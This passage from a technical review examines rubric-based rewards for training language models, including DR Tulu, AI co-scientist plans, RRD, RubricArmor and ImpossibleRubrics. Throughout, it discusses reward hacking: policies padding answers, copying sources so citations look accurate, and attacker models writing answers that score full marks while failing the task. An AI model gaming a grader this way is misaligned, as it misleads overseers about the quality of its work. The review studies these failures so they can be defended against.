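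The sample had only two student essays per level, and the models are old. The readers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from models, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it. The study therefore can't show that students generally write more creatively than models, or that training on this rubric would make a policy less creative.

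### Where readers disagree

The readers agreed fairly well on the total score but poorly on the criteria where the students did best. Park and Han measure agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when readers give identical scores and near 0 when their scores are almost unrelated. For a single reader's scores, it was 0.605 for the total, 0.185 for creative content, 0.158 for creative wording and 0.091 for natural phrasing. For natural phrasing, one reader gave every model a higher average than the students, and another gave every model a lower one.

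If a policy trained with GRPO wrote essays like these, almost every answer would get the same points for spelling and register, so the disputed criteria would have more influence on the ranking. Creative content would be especially influential because its printed scale offers only 0 or 10 points.

Averaging several readers would make the reward more reliable. If single readers agree at *r*, the average of *k* readers has a reliability of

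**k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

The total would need about 3 readers to reach 0.8, creative content about 18, and natural phrasing about 40. The last two figures are very rough because there were so few essays. Having 18 readers score 16 answers to each of 5,000 prompts would require 1.44 million readings. Answers from one policy probably also differ less from each other than essays by students and models do, which would make agreement even harder to reach.

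A model grader removes this cost, and its reward may look much less noisy because its scores tend to stay the same when it grades a response again. That consistency doesn't resolve disagreement among people. The policy learns to satisfy one fixed taste, as if it were writing for a single reader. Sampling the same grader 25 times, as RLCF does, would average out its random variation but wouldn't add anyone else's view.

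Leaving out the disputed criteria also has a drawback. Without natural phrasing and the two creativity criteria, the models' lead in the Korean study would grow from 18.35 to about 23.3 points. An essay with correct spelling and a tidy structure would lose no points for being dull. Training would then not reward the policy for keeping whatever originality it had, and criteria for a formal register or a standard structure might discourage that originality.

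More precise wording may not be enough to avoid this choice. The Korean rubric already scores creative wording by count, with 5 points for one instance and 10 for two or more. The readers still agreed poorly, probably because they first had to decide which phrases were creative.

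## Rubric rewards for research reports and research plans

Whether a report gives the right result for a clinical trial is a question of fact, while readers can disagree about whether an essay is creative. A grader can check this if the criterion states the right result, so the rubric writer has to find that result first. In late 2025, two groups of researchers had language models draw criteria from documents. One group trained a model to write reports with citations, and the other trained models to write research plans.

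### Criteria written from memory

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained a report writer, DR Tulu-8B, from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. DR Tulu-8B can search the web, open pages and search scientific papers, and it links its claims to the passages it found. It was first trained to imitate about 16,000 examples, most of them by GPT-5, and then trained with GRPO on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader.

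A model that writes a rubric from the question alone can't include anything it doesn't know, such as recent results, and its criteria tend to be vague. Shao and colleagues distinguish descriptive criteria, such as "The response should discuss benchmarks", from assertive ones that name the benchmarks. An answer can meet the descriptive criterion by discussing an invented benchmark, and a grader applying the criterion correctly would give it credit.

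When a model wrote criteria from memory, 22% were assertive, meaning that they named specific facts, compared with 56% when it saw search results first. A model with web access rated the facts in the assertive criteria as 94% correct when they were written from memory and 97% correct when they were based on search. It was told not to mark down claims it couldn't verify, so the true figures may be lower. Search seems to help more by increasing the share of criteria that name specific facts than by making those facts more accurate.

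### Adding and retiring criteria

Before training, DR Tulu ran a search on most questions and gave the top ten results to the model that writes the rubrics. The resulting criteria are used throughout training. The model is told to put several precise requirements in each criterion, which is risky because graders often credit answers that meet only some of them, as in the Scale AI study. DR Tulu's grader can give half marks, which may reduce this problem.

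At each training step, the policy writes eight reports per question. GPT-4.1 then reads the reports, the searches behind them and the existing criteria, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or newly found facts that the existing criteria miss. Negative criteria penalise faults in the reports, such as copying long passages from sources to make the citations look accurate. Other methods also derive new criteria from the policy's answers, but this one also uses retrieved documents.

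Unlike the medical rubric writers, GPT-4.1 can see the policy's mistakes. Under its instructions, negative criteria must describe active mistakes rather than missing features, and must not mirror positive criteria.

After scoring the eight reports for a question, the method drops any of these added criteria on which all eight got the same mark, since such a criterion gives GRPO no training signal. Of the rest, it keeps up to five whose marks have the highest standard deviation.

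Suppose all eight reports have clear headings, four mention an important trial and one copies long passages. With yes-or-no marks, the standard deviations are 0 for headings, 0.5 for the trial and 0.33 for copying. The method drops the criterion about headings. If five other criteria divide the reports more evenly, it also drops the one about copying. Copying may be the worst fault, but the ranking doesn't account for how much a difference matters.

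In a small experiment, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a single request for a survey paper, starting with one criterion about citing the first paper on the topic. Some answers were Python code. In response, the rubric writer added criteria against irrelevant code, which then became less common than in a run with only the original criterion. A fuller starting rubric might also have discouraged the code, so this example of the method doesn't measure how much it helps.

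Rewriting the rubrics took about 128,000 calls to the rubric writer over the full run, which had 4,000 steps with 32 questions each. The run lasted 70 days, mostly because the search services limited the number of requests.

### What the comparison with fixed rubrics showed

Shao and colleagues compared kinds of fixed rubric by training a policy with each for 500 steps, without adding criteria during training. The general rubric's criteria for every report were comprehensiveness, thoroughness, factual accuracy and coherence.

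| Training | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Rubrics from memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Search-based rubrics | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

ScholarQA-CS2 asks about scientific literature, and DeepResearchBench covers general research questions. The questions in *ResearchQA* (2025) come from survey articles. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each question has about 7.5 criteria, which are drawn from those articles and a model's knowledge, and some of them check for particular citations. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a later study of training research agents, uses all of these tests except HealthBench.

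Search-based rubrics had the best average, but the table gives only limited support for them. Every kind of rubric raised the ScholarQA-CS2 score by 7 to 10 points, and none raised any other score by more than 0.4. On ScholarQA-CS2, rubrics written from memory did as well as search-based ones. Searching's advantage was avoiding most of the losses on HealthBench and DeepResearchBench.

Even the gains on ScholarQA-CS2 may not come mainly from the rubrics. Citation quality makes up half of that score, and training also included a separate reward for citations, apparently in all of these runs.

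A longer comparison tested the added criteria by training one policy with only the initial search-based rubrics and another with rubrics that kept changing. Over 2,500 steps, the first policy fell up to 2 points behind the second, and the gap widened as training went on. The trend is more persuasive than the size of the gap because the researchers report no repeated runs.

The full reinforcement learning run raised DR Tulu's average on the four tests from 53.9 after imitation to 65.6. OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial product, averaged 64.9. DR Tulu scored higher than Deep Research only on ScholarQA-CS2 (88.3 to 79.6) and was 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on the other three. Better citations account for 11.3 of the 16.0 points that DR Tulu gained on ScholarQA-CS2 during the run.

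The policy also improved on tests scored by models other than its training grader, GPT-4.1-mini. It gained 6.4 to 16.0 points on the tests graded by GPT-4.1 and Gemini models, and 7.2 points on ResearchQA, which GPT-4.1-mini grades. Training also worked without a strong outside model. When Qwen3-8B itself wrote the criteria and graded answers against them, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models.

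When Shao and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the policy received a higher reward in training but did much worse on the tests. They suggest that a weak policy's reports may all be poor, so the grader ends up distinguishing between them by superficial features.

### Goals and criteria from published papers

For research plans, the relevant documents are papers about completed projects. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses them to train models to propose how to reach a given research goal. The main policy is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters.

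Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reads each paper and picks out up to three new ideas. For each one, it writes a research goal describing the problem the scientists faced, 15 criteria for a good plan and a summary of the paper's own solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then cuts each list to ten criteria and chooses the best example from each paper. The machine-learning training set contains 6,872 goals, each from a different paper accepted at a leading conference. Two other sets cover medicine and recent preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

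In one example, the goal is to build a system that improves the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. The first five criteria mostly repeat the goal, such as requiring the system to be automatic and to work for many tools. The other five cover things the goal doesn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

A rubric writer given only the goal might have missed these criteria, just as the models in RubricBench missed unstated requirements. But some seem to describe the original paper's method. One requires trial and error that imitates how people learn to use a tool. A plan to learn from records of real users' mistakes might work just as well and still fail that criterion.

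### A frozen copy of the policy as grader

The grader is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. It can be useful because it sees the criteria and the summary of the paper's solution, while the policy sees only the goal. For example, the grader only has to check whether a plan has a stopping rule, which is easier than realising that the plan needs one.

For each criterion, the grader lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan breaks. The guidelines require, for example, that the plan be specific, well justified and no more costly than necessary. The grader credits the criterion only if it finds no violation. Small models were often too lenient, so the grader is instructed to list the plan's weaknesses first.

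The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or incorrectly formatted. In early experiments without the length limit, plans grew much longer, as the medical answers did. The policy can still reason at greater length before writing the plan.

Both the specific criteria and the general guidelines seem to matter. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on both met 29.7% of the criteria. Training without the specific criteria lowered this to 20.9%, and training without the guidelines lowered it to 19.8%. The test also used both, which favours the policy trained on both.

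The same judge gave the summaries of the papers' own solutions only 24.1%, less than it gave the small policy's plans. Goel and colleagues attribute the low score to Llama 4 Maverick leaving important details out of the summaries. That is plausible, but it means that extra detail can make a plan outscore a description of a method that worked.

### What experts said about the criteria and plans

Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. The experts also rated the criteria, giving them an average of 4.3 out of 5 and judging 84% of them at least necessary for a good plan. These ratings support the criteria on the lists, but unlike the comparison in RubricBench, they don't show whether the lists left out anything important.

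The table shows how often the experts preferred the trained model's plan to the untrained model's.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness to a graduate student | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Sound and thorough investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

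This is stronger evidence than most studies of rubric rewards offer, because people compared the plans directly. The overall improvement was modest, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts also thought the trained model's plans were more complicated. A length limit doesn't prevent this, since a plan can propose many more experiments in the same number of words.

Goel and colleagues add that when all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the untrained model's for 2. This is about what we would expect from the 70% figure alone. If each expert had independently chosen the trained model's plan with a probability of 0.7, all three would have chosen it for about 34 goals and the untrained model's plan for about 3. The experts may therefore have agreed very little on which particular plans were better.

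### Gains under stronger graders

Part of the gain carried over to stronger graders. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the plans with the same kind of rubrics, and Goel and colleagues report relative improvements of 10% to 15% in their results section and 12% to 22% in their abstract. The policy trained on medical papers did better on the preprint goals than the one trained on preprints. It had probably learned general habits, such as giving details and planning controls, that also earn credit in other fields.

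The scores from the frozen copy kept rising, but after about step 120, the scores from Claude Sonnet 4 no longer rose with them. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which the training grader may have scored as useful precision. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100 for their main results.

The two graders disagreed most clearly on cost and effort. The training grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude rated them as less efficient. The experts' answers about feasibility support Claude's ratings. If a grader misses unnecessary steps, the policy can't learn from it to keep plans simple.

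Claude is not a fully independent check, because it helped choose the criteria and the stopping point and was also one of the three final judges. The experts are a better check, but the three models' agreement with them was limited. When the models compared plans under the experts' instructions, the kappa between their majority choice and the experts' choice was 0.297. That may be enough to show which of two policies is better on average, but it is weak evidence about individual plans.

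### What research agents miss by experts' criteria

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 101 research tasks, from business planning to history. People rather than models wrote all 2,593 criteria. Three people worked on each task, and the project took more than 2,800 hours. The writers had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but they weren't specialists in the subject of every task.

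With half credit for partly met criteria, Gemini's research agent scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. These are 2025 systems, and newer ones may do better. The three agents did fairly well on explicit requests and clear writing, but 45% to 50% of the criteria they failed involved unstated requirements or combining information from several sources. An example of an unstated requirement is that an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects even if the user doesn't ask about them.

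Sharma and colleagues call these figures failure rates, but they are shares of all failures, so a category with many criteria contributes more. Unstated requirements are one of the two largest categories. Most of those that agents missed were optional, so missing them made a report less useful but not necessarily inadequate.

Longer reports scored somewhat higher. The correlation between length and score was about 0.24 to 0.28 for the Gemini and OpenAI agents, whose reports averaged roughly 7,500 and 6,300 words. Length therefore explains less than a tenth of the variation in each agent's scores. A policy trained on these criteria could still raise its score by writing more, as the medical policies did.

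The researchers checked the model graders against marks that nine people gave to 303 reports. On yes-or-no verdicts, the graders agreed with people at a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76. With a third option for partly met criteria, agreement fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of this drop is expected, because random guessing scores about 0.5 with two options and 0.33 with three. But the drop is still a reason for caution about DR Tulu's reward, which also uses three levels.

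### When a model expands the experts' criteria

Sharma and colleagues had a model try to make experts' criteria more precise by adding examples, definitions and missing information. They told it to keep each criterion's meaning and aim for about 100 words. They also tested the opposite change, having a model remove the experts' examples. The table shows agreement between the grader and people on yes-or-no verdicts.

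| Agent that wrote the reports | Examples removed | Experts' original criteria | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

The experts' short examples helped a little. The model's additions lowered agreement by about 0.2, almost to the level of guessing.

An expert's criterion might require a report to mention a treatment's side effects. A model's expanded version might require the report to cover five specific side effects and how common each one is. A report that describes only the two most serious ones would meet the expert's criterion but fail the expanded one.

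The researchers don't mention asking people to mark the reports again with the expanded criteria. If all the human verdicts are based on the original criteria, the grader may have applied the new wording correctly. In that case, the drop would show that expansion changed what the criteria measure, and a policy trained on the expanded criteria would learn to meet requirements that the experts never set.

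Search-based criteria could have a similar problem. A rubric writer with ten search results can list many true facts that the user doesn't need. Shao and colleagues checked whether their criteria were specific and correct, but didn't ask experts whether an answer needed those facts.

### Sources and experiments outside the text

The ResearchRubrics grading prompt limits the grading model to the evidence in the document, so the model can check that a citation is present and looks relevant, but not whether the source supports the claim. A report can therefore earn credit for citing a real study that found something different from what the report says. This may be one reason criteria about references contributed few of the failures.

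Sharma and colleagues state that Gemini's reports have 111 citations with 81% accuracy and Perplexity's have 31 with 90% accuracy, but they don't explain how they checked the citations. If these are averages per report, Gemini's contain about 21 faulty citations and Perplexity's about 3, which a reader has to open the sources to find.

DR Tulu's separate citation reward does check the report against its sources. A model divides the report into claims and judges whether the cited passages support each one fully, partly or not at all. It also judges whether the passages are relevant and whether claims without citations need them. These checks determine 60% of the reward. The other 40% depends only on whether the citations point to passages that the policy retrieved, so a report with real but useless citations can still earn 0.4 out of 1.

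Shao and colleagues turned this reward off after 650 steps because it had levelled off and slowed training. A comparison up to step 1,300 showed no loss from doing so. But citation quality fell later in the full run, which suggests that rubrics alone didn't keep the citations accurate, and the team turned the reward back on for the last 650 steps.

Source checks are only as reliable as their rules. Shao and colleagues also tested DR Tulu on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. When only a source's title was available, the judge had to accept the source as support if the title looked relevant. In one printed report, a general claim about neurodevelopmental conditions cites a page whose title names a different variant at the same position in the gene. That title looks relevant, but it doesn't show that the page supports the claim. Even a passage that supports a claim may come from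 a weak study, and a report can leave out stronger studies that disagree.

A research plan is graded without the results of the experiment it proposes. Goel and colleagues didn't carry out the plans, so the 73.4% figure for better results is a prediction by experts. A plan for the documentation system could meet most of the ten criteria by including automatic trials, a stopping rule and tests on several models. It could still fail if the system mistakes temporary server faults for wrong descriptions and keeps changing documentation that was right.

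Some machine-learning plans take few enough resources to test. If the trained model's plan gave better results 70% of the time, carrying out about 50 pairs of plans would usually be enough to detect the difference. It would also show whether the extra steps that experts disliked are worth the effort.

Another problem is that the criteria come from published papers, and the machine-learning papers had all passed peer review at leading conferences. Many failed projects probably also had detailed plans, sensible controls and tests on several models. Without examples of failed plans, the rubric writer can identify the features published projects share, but not which of those features helped them succeed.

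## Correcting a rubric before training

A single reference answer doesn't show a rubric writer which of its features matter. Several answers to the same prompt provide more evidence. Three methods use such answers to look for the kinds of omissions that RubricBench exposed, repair the rubric before training, and then keep it unchanged.

### Why the best answers matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that over-optimisation, in which the reward rises while quality falls, depends mainly on whether the reward can tell excellent answers from merely good ones. They start from the usual training objective, which is the reward minus β times the policy's distance from its starting point (the KL divergence). A smaller β lets the policy move further. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

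**new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)**

At β = 0.1, this factor is 148 times as large for an answer with a reward of 1.0 as for one with a reward of 0.5. The trained policy therefore writes mostly high-reward answers, and errors in scoring the others have little effect on it.

To measure the effect, let an answer's true quality be the share of the untrained policy's answers that it beats, which runs evenly from 0 to 1. Let f convert true quality into reward, and suppose that f only changes the ranking, so that rewards also run evenly from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance the policy moves then depends only on β, and that its win rate against the untrained policy is

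**win rate = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]**

Here u is a reward value, and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the answers that receive it. The table applies the formula to a perfect reward function and to two faulty ones, each of which ranks half of the answers in reverse order.

| β | Perfect reward | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80.7% | 79.2% | 63.2% |
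| 0.1 | 90.0% | 89.8% | 59.5% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 51.0% |

The average reward is the same in all three columns and rises from 0.81 to 0.99 as β falls. When the best half is reversed, the policy gets worse as its reward rises. But this requires errors across a large part of the range. When only the best tenth is reversed, the win rate peaks at about 92.5% and then stays at or above 90%.

The theory also simplifies how rubrics fail. In it, equally good answers get the same reward, but a real rubric might score one higher because of what each happens to mention. It also leaves out ties, which are common with a short list of yes-or-no criteria. The theory is a good reason to look closely at strong answers, but it doesn't show that any particular way of rewriting a rubric will work.

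### Refining a rubric with pairs of strong answers

GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. It then receives the rubric with two answers and looks for differences that the rubric misses. It can add, rewrite, split or delete criteria. The method scores a pool of answers with the new rubric and uses the top two as the next pair. The instructions don't identify the better answer, so the new criteria depend on GPT-4.1's own judgement.

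One example question describes a girl with chills, double vision and pain at the inner corner of the eye. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both diagnose a clot in a large venous channel behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20 on the original rubric. The refined rubric adds a criterion about urgent scans and another about other nerves that may be affected. The first answer gets credit for both and scores 25 out of 27, while the second scores 22.

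The scan is a sensible addition. The first answer gets 1 point for mentioning the other nerves and 3 for linking the eye pain to an infection, but the answer as printed does neither. Either the printed answer is shortened or the grader was wrong. Without those 4 points, the first answer would lose its lead.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base using GRPO, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the same base model.

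| Training | Health, win rate | HealthBench | Finance, win rate | PRBench finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 17.2 | 5.8% | 17.4 |
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 30.0 | 26.0% | 22.2 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% | 26.9 |
| Refined with one pair, weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% | 26.9 |
| Refined with one pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% | 28.4 |
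| Refined with four pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% | 29.6 |
| Refined with four pairs, 16 models | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% | 30.2 |

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the answers to produce the win rates. The researchers used one model for both so that disagreements between two models wouldn't obscure the comparison, but this means the win rates aren't independent evidence. HealthBench and PRBench are better checks because experts wrote their criteria. Refinement added 5.1 points on HealthBench and 3.3 on PRBench. The paper reports no human comparison of the answers.

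In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics or on rubrics refined with one pair peaked early, then declined quickly in both win rate and benchmark scores. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four diverse pairs also declined, but much later.

It's less clear that the gains come from telling excellent answers apart. On pairs of strong answers, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 49.2% for rubrics refined with four Gemini pairs and 47.9% for those refined with diverse pairs, so even the best rubrics failed to pick the preferred answer about half the time. These figures count ties as errors, so they can't be compared with the accuracy of random guessing.

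Comparing strong answers also exposes few mistakes. Penalties and prohibitions made up only 6.6% of the changes to health rubrics, and more of them came from comparing the weaker model's answers than from comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The method is therefore unlikely to fix the shortage of absence-based criteria, which helped long answers with false claims score well.

### Splitting, filtering and weighting criteria

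In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) look instead for criteria that are too easy to meet. In their method, recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), a model writes a first rubric after seeing the prompt and eight sample answers, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, it might split "Recommends a treatment" into separate items for the drug, the dose and when to stop.

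One filter then discards new criteria that overlap with existing ones. Another discards those that favour answers from Llama 3 8B, a small model, over answers from GPT-4o, on the assumption that the stronger model's answers are better. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. On one set of tasks, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

More criteria help less if they tend to agree. In the simplest case that Shen and colleagues analyse, *m* equally useful criteria with correlation ρ are worth

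**m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 7 criteria to 20 only raises this number from 2.5 to 3.0. The method therefore gives less weight to criteria that rise and fall together:

**weights ∝ Σ^(−1/2) · 1**

Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores, and **1** is a list of ones. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is unrelated to them, the first two get a weight of about 0.75 each and the third gets 1. The pair then counts for about 1.5 instead of 2, so the weighting reduces double counting but doesn't remove it.

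GPT-4o judged 55.6% of the pairs in JudgeBench correctly without a rubric and 73.3% with RRD. On PPE, a set of 10,200 preferences between chatbot answers, its accuracy rose from 67.1% to 73.7%. People supplied these preferences, so this test is independent of the model that repaired the rubrics.

Much of the JudgeBench gain seems to come from Gemini's answers. When all the sample answers came from GPT-4o, accuracy was only 62.3%. JudgeBench questions have objectively correct answers, and a stronger model's solution can give the rubric writer the correct one, as a reference answer would.

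The same study also tests a rubric writer that sees sample answers but doesn't refine the rubric by comparing pairs, a comparison missing from *Chasing the Tail*. With GPT-4o, these rubrics reached 66.8% on JudgeBench and 64.7% on PPE, compared with 67.6% and 66.4% for the *Chasing the Tail* method. In this test, seeing good answers accounted for most of that method's advantage over rubrics written from the prompt alone.

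Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter based on model strength can discard good criteria where people prefer caution, brevity, admitted uncertainty or a refusal, and they recommend turning it off in such cases. Two later studies re-ran RRD with equal weights and found that it ranked pairs of answers to safety prompts about 9 to 10 points less accurately than an unrefined rubric did.

### What a 160% rise in reward means

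Shen and colleagues trained two small policies on 4,000 prompts from WildChat, with GPT-4o writing the rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B grading the answers.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in training reward, RRD | up to 160% | up to 60% |
| Rise in training reward, earlier rubric methods | about 10–20% | about 10–20% |
| BiGGen Bench, before training | 77.9 | 67.0 |
| BiGGen Bench, *Chasing the Tail* | 78.6 | 67.3 |
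| BiGGen Bench, RRD | 82.8 | 71.1 |

BiGGen Bench covers general tasks such as planning and reasoning, with separate criteria for each question. Scores on it rose by about 6% in relative terms, far less than the rewards did.

The rewards can't be compared across methods because each method measures its policy on its own rubrics. If an untrained policy meets 80% of a set of broad criteria, its reward can rise by at most 25%. If another method splits those criteria until the same policy meets only 25% of them, reaching 65% raises the reward by 160%, even though the policy still fails 35% of the criteria. RRD replaces easy criteria with harder ones, so its policy probably starts with a lower reward.

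Some of the rise may also come from policies exploiting the rubric. Scoring every policy with the same held-out rubrics would at least make the methods' scores comparable.

RRD does better on the benchmarks, though by less than the rewards suggest. Its safety scores on BiGGen Bench held up better than the re-runs on safety prompts would predict. Llama's rose from 70.1 to 70.9, while *Chasing the Tail* lowered it to 60.8. On HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B gained 12.5 points for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy. But models graded these answers, and a larger gain in completeness than in accuracy could still hide an increase in false claims, as it did in the Scale AI study.

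### Attacking the rubric

Both methods learn from other models' answers, which were not written to exploit the rubric. A policy in training may find worse answers that score just as well. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for such answers before training begins.

The RubricArmor method starts with a rubric written from the prompt alone. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect. If a grader gives the answer full marks, a quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious. If it is, a repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch it. The grader marks the answer again under the new rubric, and a reviewer checks that the repair wouldn't penalise valid answers. The loop stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row with no accepted change.

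The attacks expose two main kinds of defect, omitted criteria and vague criteria. In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repair adds a fact to check. In the other, a criterion requires a definition of convergence without saying what a correct one contains, so a wrong definition passes. The repair spells out the definition.

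This process corrects each rubric separately and doesn't train the rubric writer, which would make the same mistakes on the next prompt. The repairs mostly rewrite existing criteria, and the average number of criteria per rubric on JudgeBench rose only from 4.36 to 4.66. Even after the Paris repair, an answer could give the wrong population without losing credit.

Averaged over nine sets of answer pairs, accuracy rose from 70.1% with the original rubrics to 77.1% with the corrected ones. *Chasing the Tail* reached 74.0% and RRD 72.1%. Writing out the flawed answers seems to matter, because accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects. The benefit also depends on the model. JudgeBench accuracy rose by 11.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, but by only 0.9 points with GLM-5.1.

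Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 WildChat prompts.

| Policy and test | Untrained | Original rubrics | *Chasing the Tail* | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 28.9 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.0 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HealthBench-Hard | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 27.2 |
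| Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.9 | 29.6 | 30.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 35.3 | 36.0 | 36.9 | 37.9 |

The AlpacaEval scores are win rates corrected for answer length. RubricArmor did best in every row, but its lead over *Chasing the Tail* was often only a point or two. On the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, it came first for only one of the three policies. That is disappointing for a method meant to catch answers like the one about Paris.

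Yang and colleagues do not directly measure reward hacking during training, for example with the exploitation rate. They offer the length-corrected scores as indirect evidence that their rubrics reduce it.

By default, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writes the rubric, attacks it, confirms the defects, makes the repairs and reviews them. If the model treats a false claim as true, it may miss the error in all of these roles. The graders and final judges are other models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, so the benchmarks are more independent of Gemini than the repairs are. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the rubric, but report no human check of the confirmed defects.

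*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same first author, addresses the opposite fault, which is including criteria that a good answer doesn't need. Its method builds a rubric one criterion at a time and tests each with two pairs of answers. For the first pair, a model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it so that it no longer does. For the second, it writes the best answer it can without meeting the criterion, then edits that answer to meet it. The criterion stays only if, in both pairs, the model picks the version that meets it. A demand for two separate reasoning steps in a simple question about prime numbers fails this test, because a good one-step answer gains nothing from a second step. The method averaged 79.2% on the same nine sets of pairs, compared with 76.0% for *Chasing the Tail* in that paper's tests. RubricArmor's 77.1%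 isn't directly comparable, since it used a different model to write rubrics. Here too, a single model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) proposes the criteria, writes the answers and compares them, while GPT-4.1 judges the trained policies. The evidence again comes from benchmarks, not from people reading the trained policies' answers.

### Questions with no supported answer

RubricArmor cites the benchmark *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) as related work but doesn't test its own rubrics on it. Each of the benchmark's 169 tasks demands a conclusion that the supplied documents can't support, and an honest answer has to say so. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, and Claude Opus 5 then writes an answer designed to score well on it. The attack succeeds if this answer scores at least as high as a prepared honest one and breaks a list of rules about what the evidence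 allows.

One task asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and give no such probability. A Claude Sonnet model wrote the rubric, which requires "0.0%" for full credit on one criterion, as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. Requiring this mistake is worse than omitting a criterion. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

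Attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of rubrics on 150 tasks, depending on which of 11 models wrote the rubrics. On 45 harder tasks the range was 36% to 98%, but Qin and colleagues chose these tasks because attacks had already beaten at least two of three reference models. Rubrics based on the rules withstood all 45 attacks. The attacker can read the rubric and is far stronger than most policies in these studies, so the rates measure how often rubrics can be exploited and don't predict how often a policy would learn to exploit them in training.

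Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. On the harder tasks, the success rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. The smaller drop for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 42% to 36%, could easily be chance. The researchers didn't check whether the instruction also made rubrics reward refusing to answer questions that do have answers.

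The rates also depend on which model checks the rules. Given the same 45 attacks and scores, Claude Opus 5 counted 15 successes, Gemini 3.8 Flash counted 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol counted 34. In a separate check, people agreed with the model's verdict in 38 of 40 cases. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to settle which of the three is right.

This matters for RubricArmor because its repairs also depend on a model noticing the defect. A model that writes "0.0%" into a rubric may accept the same reasoning when it acts as the quality judge, and the rubric would pass every round unchanged. Running RubricArmor on these tasks would show how often this happens, if other models handled the attacks and rule checks and people reviewed the disputed cases.

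## Changing the rubric during training

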